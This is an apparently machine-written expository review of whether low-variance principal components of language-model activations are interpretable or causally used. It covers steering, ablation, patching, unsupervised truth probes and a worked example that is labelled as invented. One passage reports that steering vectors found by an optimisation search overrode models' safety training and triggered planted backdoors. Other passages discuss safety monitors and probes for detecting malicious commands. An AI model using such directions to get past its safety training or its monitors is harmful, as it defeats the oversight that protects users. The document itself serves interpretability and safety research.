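Even a property that correlates with a component at 0.19 is a poor name for it. The property accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the component's scores. If both quantities are bell-shaped, guessing whether a sentence is above the median on the component from whether it is above the median on the property will be right about 56% of the time. A component can therefore pass a very strict significance test and still have no useful description.

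The correction also hides weak but real relationships. A true correlation of 0.15, measured on 600 sentences, will reach the stricter threshold only about one time in five. Repeating the test on new sentences is usually better. The researcher keeps the axes fixed, tests every pair at the 5% level, and then retests the significant pairs on another 600 sentences. Of the 512 false findings, about 13 will be significant again in the same direction. A true correlation of 0.15 will pass both rounds more than nine times in ten. A third round would leave less than one false finding on average.

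Neither method works as well when a language model writes the descriptions, because nobody knows how many properties it chose from. Suppose it can recognise 1,000 unrelated properties, each present in 30% of passages. The chance that five random passages all share a particular property is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, so on average all five will share two or three of the 1,000 properties by accident. With 15 random passages, the number Korznikov and colleagues use, the chance that all of them share even one property is about one in 70,000.

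Choosing the best results after scoring causes the same problem. If we test 512 worthless descriptions on 100 passages each, half of them positive, the scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 512 will typically score about 65%. A researcher who reports only that component, with its description and top passages, will seem to have found a moderately interpretable direction. The same description would score about 50% on 100 new passages.

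## Whether the model's behaviour depends on low-variance directions

A component might affect what the model writes even if nobody can describe it. Researchers can test any component, described or not, equally well by changing the activation along it while the model is running and checking whether the output changes.

### Removing a component and pushing along it

To remove a component, the researcher gives every activation the average score on it:

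$$h' = h - \big(w^\top(h-\bar{h})\big)\,w$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $w$ is the component. Everything at right angles to $w$ is unchanged. Some researchers instead set the score to zero, which also removes the average and can do more damage.

To push along a component, often called steering, the researcher adds a multiple of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Removing components and pushing along them can give opposite rankings of the same components. Suppose the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changes by $g$ for every unit of movement along $w$. Removal moves a typical activation by about one standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so it changes the preference by about $g\sqrt{\lambda}$. A push of size $\alpha$ changes it by $g\alpha$, whatever the variance.

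Suppose component A has a standard deviation of 10 and a $g$ of 0.1, and component B has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a $g$ of 1. Removing A changes the preference by 1, and removing B changes it by 0.1. A push of 5 along A changes the preference by 0.5, and the same push along B changes it by 5. A's effect is therefore ten times B's under removal but a tenth of B's under the push.

The push of 5 is half a standard deviation for A and 50 standard deviations for B, which is far outside the range that ordinary text produces. It is fairer to push each component by the same number of its own standard deviations, and in this example doing so gives the same ranking as removal.

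Random directions are a common control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) counts a direction as causally relevant only if adding it has a significantly larger effect than adding any of 100 random directions of the same length or 10 directions based on irrelevant pairs of tokens. This guards against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect. But activations vary less along a late principal component than along a random direction, where the variance is roughly the average across all dimensions. A push of the same length therefore takes activations further outside their normal range along the late component than along a random direction.

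### Removing the first ten components

Some evidence fits the assumption that later components matter little. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for layers where a model's activations change most sharply compared with neighbouring layers. Layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat was one of them. They computed principal components from each prompt's last-token activations, removed the leading ones at that layer, and tested the model on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice common-sense benchmark.

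Without the first component, the model dropped its usual response format and gave the answer directly. The answer's meaning stayed the same in 87% of cases. In 62% the change was to stock phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response", in 21% the model reworded the answer in other ways, and 17% of the answers were identical. Without the first three components, the model instead gave a rationale for each option and assessed it. Removing components 4 to 10 as well mostly changed the phrasing.

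The percentages cover only the first component. The findings about the first three and the first ten come from a case study of one model on one dataset, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Removing a high-variance component also moves the activations further, which biases the test towards the early components. Even the leading components weren't always influential, since the same removals at layers 6 and 20 didn't affect the final answers.

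Liu and colleagues also found that removing more than ten components gradually made the rationales worse. This is evidence against the idea that everything after the first few components is irrelevant. The later components could jointly carry information that the rationales depend on, or it could be that enough damage of any kind makes a model's output worse. Removing random directions with the same total variance would help distinguish these explanations.

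### Equal importance and unequal variance

In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance how much each feature should matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks where they had set the importance of each feature.

One network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to compute two features, each as a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the number of 1s among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and they were equally important to the task because each determined one output. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. The variance it accounted for kept growing even while the network was learning the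 hard feature.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, which matched the two values of the easy feature. With only these two components, the network still got every easy output right, but its hard outputs were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead harmed the easy feature more than the hard one. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into lower-ranked components.

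Lampinen and colleagues then tested causal use directly. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations the feature predicts when it is present and when it is absent, and added multiples of that difference to the network's activations. This could flip the network's answer about the chosen feature on every test item without changing its answers about the other. (An extremely large push along the hard feature's direction did affect the easy one.)

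Flipping the hard feature took a much smaller push. A feature that is on half the time and adds $s$ to the score when it is on has variance $s^2/4$ and standard deviation $s/2$, so switching it from off to on takes a push of $s$, or two standard deviations. If the hard feature has a twenty-fifth of the easy feature's variance, flipping it takes a push only a fifth as long, though each push is two of its own feature's standard deviations.

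Besides difficulty, a feature's frequency and its place in the output order also affected how much variance it took up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. Some of that gap follows directly from the frequencies, since at equal strength $s$ the rarer feature has a variance of $0.09s^2$ rather than $0.25s^2$. In transformers trained to report several features in sequence, the features reported earlier tended to take up more variance near the output.

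These were small networks with artificial tasks, and the researchers ran the pushing experiment on only one of them. The bias towards easy features also isn't universal. With the common training algorithm Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, hard features had slightly more variance. The results still refute the general rule that a feature's variance measures its importance to the computation. They are much weaker evidence about component 512 of a language model, because the hard feature in the main example was among the first four components.

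### Weak directions of the output matrix

There is another sense in which a direction can be weak. The output matrix $W$, which turns the last activation into a number for each vocabulary token, amplifies some directions more than others, and singular value decomposition ranks them by how much. The singular value of a direction $w$ in that ranking is

$$\sigma = \lVert Ww\rVert$$

whereas the variance of the scores along $w$ is $w^\top C w$. The singular value depends only on the model's weights, and the variance depends on the activations that a set of texts produces. A direction can therefore have an enormous variance and a tiny singular value, or the reverse.

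In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which he calls "dark". In Llama 2 13B, these are 256 of the 5,120 dimensions. These directions have little direct effect on the next token.

Cancedda removed sets of directions at various layers and measured how well the model predicted 405 English prompts. When he removed directions after an early layer, predictions stayed poor until he restored the darkest 5%. This was because of the attention sink at the start of the text. An early layer writes a very large vector at the start token, almost entirely in dark directions, and this token absorbs surplus attention from other tokens.

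To check this explanation, he swapped the dark parts of the activations between different texts, which leaves the start token unchanged because it is the same in every text. Restoring the darkest directions no longer made a sudden difference, but it did when he filtered only the start token. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 24%.

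Cancedda found that the model depends heavily on "dark" directions, which barely affect its output directly. This isn't evidence about low-variance components, because if the sample includes the start token, that token's very large vector probably ends up mostly in the first component, which has the highest variance. The result is more a reason for caution about naming directions from the tokens they promote, since that method uses the output matrix and would miss what dark directions do.

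Sun and colleagues found a second use for such directions in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for sparse autoencoder features aligned with the ten weakest directions of the output matrix. Fewer than 1% of the features near the end of the model qualified, but three quarters of those were dense (active on more than 10% of tokens). The passages that activated them had no clear pattern, and the tokens they promoted were mostly uninterpretable. Yet removing some of them changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen features did.

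The effect comes mainly from normalisation, the step that rescales an activation by its overall size before the output matrix. Suppose an activation has a useful part, which affects the output, of length 3 and no component along a weak direction. Dividing by the total length gives the useful part a length of 1. If the weak component grows to 4, the total length becomes 5 and the useful part shrinks to 0.6. If one token's logit had been 2 above that of its only rival, the gap would shrink to 1.2 and the token's probability would fall from 88% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the effect largely disappeared.

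These weak directions also hold a large share of the activation's length, so they needn't be low-variance components.

### Choosing directions by what they change

Researchers who want directions that affect behaviour can search for them directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they look for

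$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \lVert h_{\text{late}}(\theta) - h_{\text{late}}(0)\rVert$$

where $R$ is a fixed length. The search uses neither labels nor variance, and a single prompt is enough. Some of the vectors it found overrode a model's safety training. Others triggered backdoors, hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, or brought out abilities it didn't normally show. Random vectors of the same length usually led to nothing more than rewording, so the model is far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

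A successor called deep causal transcoding learns many such directions at once. As *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes it, the method approximates the downstream change by

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\left(e^{v_\ell\cdot\theta}-1\right)u_\ell$$

Each $v_\ell$ is a direction to push along at the early layer, $u_\ell$ is the resulting direction of change at the later one, and $\alpha_\ell$ scales the effect. Because of the exponential, large pushes have disproportionate effects. If $v_\ell\cdot\theta$ rises from 0.1 to 3, the term in brackets rises from about 0.11 to about 19. A researcher could rank these directions by $\alpha_\ell$ and principal components by $\lambda_j$, but the two rankings may differ.

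Neither method establishes that the model uses the direction on ordinary text, because a vector of length $R$ may take the activations somewhere they never normally go. One remedy would be to limit the push in standard deviations instead:

$$\sum_j \frac{(v_j\cdot\theta)^2}{\lambda_j} \le R^2$$

where $v_j$ is now principal component $j$. Under this limit, the longest possible push along a component with a variance of 0.0001 is a hundredth of the longest push along one with a variance of 1. If the search still chose late components, that would be much stronger evidence that they matter.

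Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour either. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* builds on Mack and Turner's method and reports hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that make a model do much the same thing. If the model had just one natural direction for writing code, that direction's squared cosines with 800 perpendicular vectors would sum to at most 1, as with the morality probe and the components, so the typical cosine would be at most about 0.035. Adding one of the vectors, scaled to length 100, would then typically move the activation by at most 3.5 along the natural direction. That might be enough to make the model write code, or the model might have many ways of producing the same behaviour.

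Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but its effect varies between samples and is unreliable for many behaviours. An average effect is therefore weaker evidence of causal use than an effect that holds across individual texts.

### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that an intervention can mislead even when it changes the output in exactly the expected way. They studied patching, which gives one text's activation the score that another text has on a chosen direction:

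$$h_B' = h_B + (w^\top h_A - w^\top h_B)\,w$$

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which always equals $x$. An input of 1 gives the activation $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third entry from the second activation into the first gives $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5, the same as for an input of 5.

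Patching along $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, a direction that doesn't involve the third entry, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. But the network never computes its output this way without the patch. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero without the patch. The patch uses the variation in the first entry to make the second nonzero.

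The dormant entry has zero variance, so principal component analysis would rank it last. Removing it doesn't change the output, but pushing along it does. A low-ranked component of a language model's activations could behave the same way, and testing it only by pushing along it would then make it seem important even though the model doesn't use it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a text like "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed the milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They searched for directions that would make the model respond as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, so a successful patch produces the wrong name. They tried this in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's feed-forward part, which earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. A fall of 100% in the table means that,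 on average, the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
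| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward component had a large effect, even though patching the whole component did not change the output in the intended way. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, which shouldn't happen if the direction carries the model's own signal. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

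Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same check would reject good directions. Everyone agrees that the third entry is the real route in the toy network. When Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part and patched along what was left, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the real route also looked like an illusion.

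That result depends on not rescaling the direction after removing its disconnected part, which shortens it to a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again. The misleading direction passes too, because what remains of it points the same way, along $(0, 2, 1)$. So the toy network can't show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating its activation space would make the misleading direction the real route.

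Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers too weak an effect to count as a finding, and note that a model's preference for the right name can fall by a large fraction when its probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name goes from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has fallen by half. But GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7% would cut them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a fall of this size matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and three such contributions would be enough to flip it.

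The two teams agree more than a reader would expect from their papers' titles. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70% of answers by changing the residual stream, but only 4% by changing the feed-forward part. They conclude that the feed-forward part has hardly any information about the order of the names. They mainly object to the word "illusion", because they see variation in directions that later steps ignore as a plain fact about the geometry of activations.

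The dispute is a good reason to use both interventions on principal components. Pushing activations along a component shows that the model could respond to it, while removing the component shows whether the model responds to its normal variation. Most of the neurofeedback research concerns the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think misleading directions are less likely.

### Influence without a fixed meaning

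Sun and colleagues also found directions in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that changed what the model wrote about but had no single topic. These directions came in opposite pairs. In one text, one direction in a pair seemed to track facts about casinos, and its opposite seemed to track the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers pushed its activations towards one end of a direction or the other while it continued a text. Another language model then judged which end's example passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, it rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

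Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may represent whichever subject is currently active, which can differ from text to text. They can't rule out that it instead represents one general property too abstract to describe. Either way, pushing activations along it has a consistent effect within a text, and a description based on passages from many texts would probably score badly.

These directions lie largely outside the top five components, but they could be at component 10 or component 500. If a late component worked this way, removing it would affect the model's behaviour even though no short description would predict the component's scores. So evidence that a model uses component 512 would not show that the component has a nameable meaning, and failing to find a name for it is little reason to think the model doesn't use it.

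## What goes wrong when later components are assumed meaningless, and what to measure instead

A researcher who assumes that component 512 is meaningless will usually interpret a model's success at predicting its labels as introspection, and failure as the limit of introspection. Both interpretations can be wrong, and the same assumption causes problems in safety research unrelated to introspection.

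### Success that the text explains

Suppose a model predicts the labels for component 512 with 60% accuracy. A weak correlation is enough to explain this. If some property of the text has a correlation of 0.31 with the score, and both are bell-shaped, guessing the label from that property will be right 60% of the time. The property accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the score, so a reader could easily miss it in the component's top sentences. Several weaker properties could also produce the same accuracy. Ten unrelated properties, each with a correlation of 0.1, give about 53% accuracy individually and 60% together.

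This is why the text-only probes are more informative than a failed search for a name. Singh and colleagues add that predicting a label isn't introspective just because the label is computed from the model's hidden states. A model also uses its hidden states to tell whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Someone who misses this might trust a model's reports about internal states that leave no trace in the text, even though reporting those states is much harder than the task the model passed.

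### Failure that the axis explains

Ji-An and colleagues found that models control late components poorly, and concluded that a model can control only 32 to 128 dimensions of its activations. A model might also fail to control a late component for more ordinary reasons.

One reason accuracy may be low on later components is that the signal is weak. As Singh and colleagues describe the method, the model predicts the labels in a fresh run, where each sentence follows 256 labelled examples and so will have a slightly different score than it would on its own. Suppose this shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every axis. Even a model with perfect self-monitoring, which reads its current score exactly, would then get 91% of the labels right on an early component with a standard deviation of 1, but only 60% on a late one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

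The other reason is that the axis is unstable. If a late component is an accidental mixture of many neighbouring directions, 256 labels might be too few for a model to learn that mixture, even if it could report each direction separately.

The difference matters in practice because Ji-An and colleagues suggest building safety monitors on directions that models control poorly. If a model fails on component 512 because small changes in context swamp the score, a monitor that uses the same score has the same problem.

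### A search for truth that found other things

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the direction an unsupervised method found is the concept they were looking for. The best-documented case concerns truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model "knows" even when it writes something false, for instance because it is imitating a common misconception. They wanted to do this without labels, because people can't supply reliable labels for hard enough questions.

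Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Compute the model's activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the final word itself doesn't dominate.
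3. Use a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise it. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises such a probe. If $p^+$ is 0.9 and $p^-$ is 0.2, the total loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If both are 0.5, it is $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

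Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers counted whichever gave the higher accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

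Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting one activation in each pair from the other and taking the first principal component of the differences. This scored 70.1%, almost as well as CCS, and used no logic beyond the pairing. They took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in these models. It could equally be a sign that the method finds whatever is prominent, and that truth happened to be prominent in these datasets.

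Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued for the second reading. They first proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, and write $h = 1$ if it does and $h = 0$ if it doesn't. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

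$$\big[h - h\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

which is the lowest possible. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it.

To test what training does find, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. The first principal component now separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. CCS results varied with its random starting values, and in a substantial share of the 50 runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by Banana and Shed. In a more natural version, they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review.

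A subtler prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers on those texts. The principal component still mostly predicted the correct topics, so these methods don't always fail on the same prompts.

Even "Alice's opinion" might be the wrong name for the direction. Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that it may reflect only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, and their results fit both descriptions.

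### Why variance did most of the work

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS behaves so much like principal component analysis. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with the full loss and with each half alone. On statements about which country a city is in, the full loss gave 99% accuracy and the confidence loss alone gave 98%. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of truth, gave only 70% by itself.

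Low-variance directions are trivially consistent. If the activations barely vary along a direction, a probe of fixed length gives every statement a probability near 0.5, and any two such probabilities add up to about 1. The confidence loss rules these directions out by favouring directions where the activations vary a lot. This helps the probe find truth when truth has high variance, but makes finding it harder when some other feature does.

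To remove this bias, Schouten and Bloem measure consistency relative to variance. If $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the centred scores of the two versions of statement $i$, one form of their method looks for the direction with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2}{\sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big]}$$

This ratio is 0 if the two scores are always opposite and 2 if they are always equal. Shrinking every score by a factor of ten leaves it unchanged, so low variance gives a direction no advantage. Solving an eigenvalue equation requires no random starting point and yields a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. On one dataset of sentence pairs, 30 CCS probes trained from different random starts ranged in accuracy from 49% to 90%. Someone who had trained only the worst of them might have concluded that the model didn't represent the answer.

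The ranked list also helps catch wrong names. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction from a closely related version of the method predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. Its most extreme examples contrasted bad events ("His guests went hungry") with good ones ("His guests were gracious"), so it seemed to track sentiment. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The name "sentiment" needs testing too, because it came from reading extreme examples, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions the same way.

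Other repairs have had mixed results. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, group the activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately, which should remove a distraction like Banana and Shed. But the most prominent feature that remains may not be truth. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels instead of a direction, choosing ones that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS at its best layer.

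A high score on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a method will avoid other distracting features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, principal components, a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, and probes trained on an easy labelled task (which of two numbers is larger). When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On news comments, most picked out toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else. Combining methods helped only partly, and no method was reliable on all the tests. Some of these methods don't use directions, so the problem isn't limited to principal components.

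### Discarding the component that was needed

Researchers sometimes keep only the leading principal components before they train a probe, to limit overfitting when they have few examples. Schouten and Bloem's results show how much useful information this can discard. They took the differences between paired activations at the full stop of each statement and tested the first five components one at a time. On statements about cities, the first component had an accuracy of 51% and the second 97%. On statements that compare numbers, the first had an accuracy of 56% and the fourth 94%.

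A rare feature can end up much further down the list than those leading components, since its variance depends on how often it appears. Canavan and colleagues used the realistic example of spotting malicious sequences of computer commands when half, 1% or none of the training set is malicious. The variance due to malice is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at half. With no malicious sequences, it is zero, and no method that ranks directions by variance can find the feature.

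Discarding later components would probably make a safety probe much less accurate. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and malicious code shifts them by five times the noise in any one direction. A probe with access to every dimension would rank a malicious example above a safe one more than 99.9% of the time. If one example in a thousand is malicious, the feature adds only 2.5% to the variance along its own direction, too little to stand out. If the feature is also unrelated to the top 50 components, keeping only those components preserves, on average, about $\sqrt{50/4096} = 11\%$ of the shift. The remaining shift is about half the size of the noise, and the best probe ranks the malicious example higher only 65% of the time.

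A real feature might do better, because malicious code probably resembles other code that connects to networks or deletes files, and those more common features may be in the top 50 components. None of the studies described here tests this directly for a safety probe. But researchers can easily check the risk by training the probe with and without the later components and comparing how well each version detects the rare cases, instead of choosing a cut-off by the share of variance explained.

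### No word for it

A direction might also represent a distinction that the model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call this a xeno-representation in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They argue that researchers can locate, measure and change one without being able to say what it means.

One argument for this possibility is based on counting. There are only countably many finite descriptions, since they can be listed in order of length. If a model had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups, so some divisions would have no finite description. An actual model has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ ways of dividing them, nearly all of which have no short description.

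Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these divisions are arbitrary and that no model would use them. Their argument therefore allows for indescribable content but doesn't show that any model has it. The argument also doesn't apply to principal components. Pierucci and colleagues count "the refusal direction exceeds threshold $t$" as a finite description. By that standard, "the score on component 128 is above the median" is also a finite description, because the component can be written as 4,096 16-bit numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes. A component may still lack a description in terms of the text.

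Their point about how researchers search is stronger. A probe needs labels for a concept someone has already thought of, and people tend to judge even unsupervised methods by whether they can name the results. Both practices favor familiar concepts, so the fact that the literature is full of them is little evidence that models contain nothing else.

To find candidates, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that recur across contexts, have specific effects when researchers intervene on them, and resist stable description. They also want controls, including matched random directions and a final test on independent data. An ordinary mixture could still pass, such as the component from the earlier example, "in the past tense" minus "about money". It would recur in any large sample, pushing along it would change what the model writes, and people would describe it differently depending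 on which sentences they saw. Yet nothing about it is alien, and a search over pairs of directions would find both ingredients. Pierucci and colleagues do allow that a candidate may turn out to have a familiar meaning.

They report no experiments of their own, and the xeno-representations they list are hypothetical. One of them makes distant words more likely to share a letter, and they say people could describe it completely. The nearest real candidates here are probably the paired directions that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma, which steer the topic within a text but have no fixed topic across texts. So if we can't find a name for a direction, concluding that its meaning is alien to us is as big a leap as concluding that it has none.

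### Component 128, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know what information component 128 carries at layer 16 of a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. She has 40,000 sentences from news articles, and she chose the component before seeing any results, so she doesn't have to correct for testing hundreds of components.

She begins with a split-half check. She fits the components separately on two random halves of the data and compares the axes, ignoring signs. Component 128 from half A has a cosine of only 0.31 with component 128 from half B, and its best match in half B is component 131, at 0.58. She then adds up its squared cosines with a whole band of components from half B:

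$$\sum_{k=100}^{160} \cos^2\!\big(v^{A}_{128},\, v^{B}_{k}\big) = 0.93$$

A random direction would score about 0.015, so the band is stable but the axis isn't. She can make claims about the band, or about one fixed vector, but not about "component 128". A cosine of 0.95 or more would have let her refer to the component by its number. If the sum had also been close to 0.015, the axis would have been mostly an accident of the sample. She keeps the vector from half A, calls it $w$, and doesn't refit it.

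Next she runs a text-only baseline. The model sees 256 labelled sentences in a prompt and predicts the labels of 2,000 new ones with 64% accuracy. A second language model of similar size gets 63% with the same prompts. A probe on the layer-0 embeddings gets 58% when trained on 256 sentences and 71% when trained on 20,000. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the first model has no clear advantage over the second. The 71% result shows that the text contains more information about the labels than either model used. If the second model and the probe had both stayed near 50%, she could have concluded that the first model had information they lacked, but not that a better baseline would also have failed.

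To find out whether $w$ is special, she compares it with 99 random directions that have the same variance. She builds each one from the same band:

$$u = \sum_{k=100}^{160} c_k v_k, \qquad \sum_k c_k^2 = 1, \qquad \sum_k c_k^2 \lambda_k \approx \lambda_w$$

The $c_k$ are random weights, $\lambda_k$ is the variance of component $k$, and $\lambda_w$ is the variance along $w$. She discards any direction whose variance differs from $\lambda_w$ by more than 5%. Matching the variance without drawing from the same band can produce a bad control. If component 1 has 100 times the variance of $w$, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to component 1 and almost no variance from other components would match $w$ in variance, but its score would be almost entirely determined by component 1.

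The model's accuracy on the random directions averages 61%, and 17 of the 99 beat $w$. So she can learn something about the band from $w$'s 64%, but nothing particular about $w$. If $w$ had beaten all 99, she would have good reason to think it was unusual, since that would happen by luck only once in a hundred times.

To test whether $w$ can be described, she mixes it in with the random directions so that nobody knows which is which. A language model sees high-scoring, middling and low-scoring sentences for each direction and writes a description. For $w$ it writes "advice to the reader (high) versus reports of past events (low)". A second model, which hasn't seen any scores, uses the description to guess whether new sentences score above or below the median. For $w$, it is right 66% of the time on new sentences from the news articles, more often than for any random direction. On posts from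 a legal forum it is right 53% of the time, and it does better for 40 of the random directions. She can say that $w$ is describable in news articles, but she can't claim that it has a general meaning.

She also checks the reverse, whether the score predicts the property. When she compares a new sentence of advice with a report of a past event, both from the news, the advice scores higher 70% of the time. No random direction exceeds 60%. Advice is therefore decodable from $w$, at least in news text. If the score had predicted the property but the description had failed, she would have called it decodable but not describable.

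Then, while the model continues news stories, she pushes its activations two standard deviations along $w$. The share of continuations that address the reader rises from 20% to 31%, and pushing the other way lowers it to 12%. Pushing along each random direction by two of its own standard deviations never changes the share by more than 4 points. These pushes show that the model can respond to $w$, but not that it ordinarily does, so she also removes $w$. She does this only in stories that score well above average, because over all stories the rises and falls would cancel out. The share in those stories falls from 28% to 21%, so the model also responds to the normal variation along $w$.

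The last intervention tests whether the model's reports depend on the score. She takes sentences that score one standard deviation below the median and, leaving the text unchanged, shifts their activations to one standard deviation above it during the run in which the model gives the label. The model's answer changes in 6% of cases, compared with 5% for equal shifts along random directions. Its reports don't depend on the score, and the text remains the better explanation for its 64%.

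If the answer had changed in 60% of cases, the text couldn't have explained the change, because the text stayed the same. That would be good evidence that the model had access to the activation. It would still fall short of introspection in the strong sense Singh and colleagues have in mind, because a push towards "advice" might make the model read the sentence as advice and label it as it would any other sentence.

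Any claim about a numbered component, as opposed to a fixed vector, needs the split-half check. The table lists what else each claim needs.

| Claim about a direction | Checks it needs |
|---|---|
| Describable | A description written blind predicts scores on new text, better than descriptions of variance-matched random directions do. A claim of general meaning also needs text from another dataset. |
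| Decodable | The score predicts the property on new text, better than scores on matched random directions do. |
| Causally used | Pushing within the normal range and removing the direction both change the output consistently, and more than the same changes along matched random directions. |
| Reported through privileged access | The model beats text-only predictors, including another language model, that have the same examples. Its report also follows the score when the score changes and the text doesn't. |
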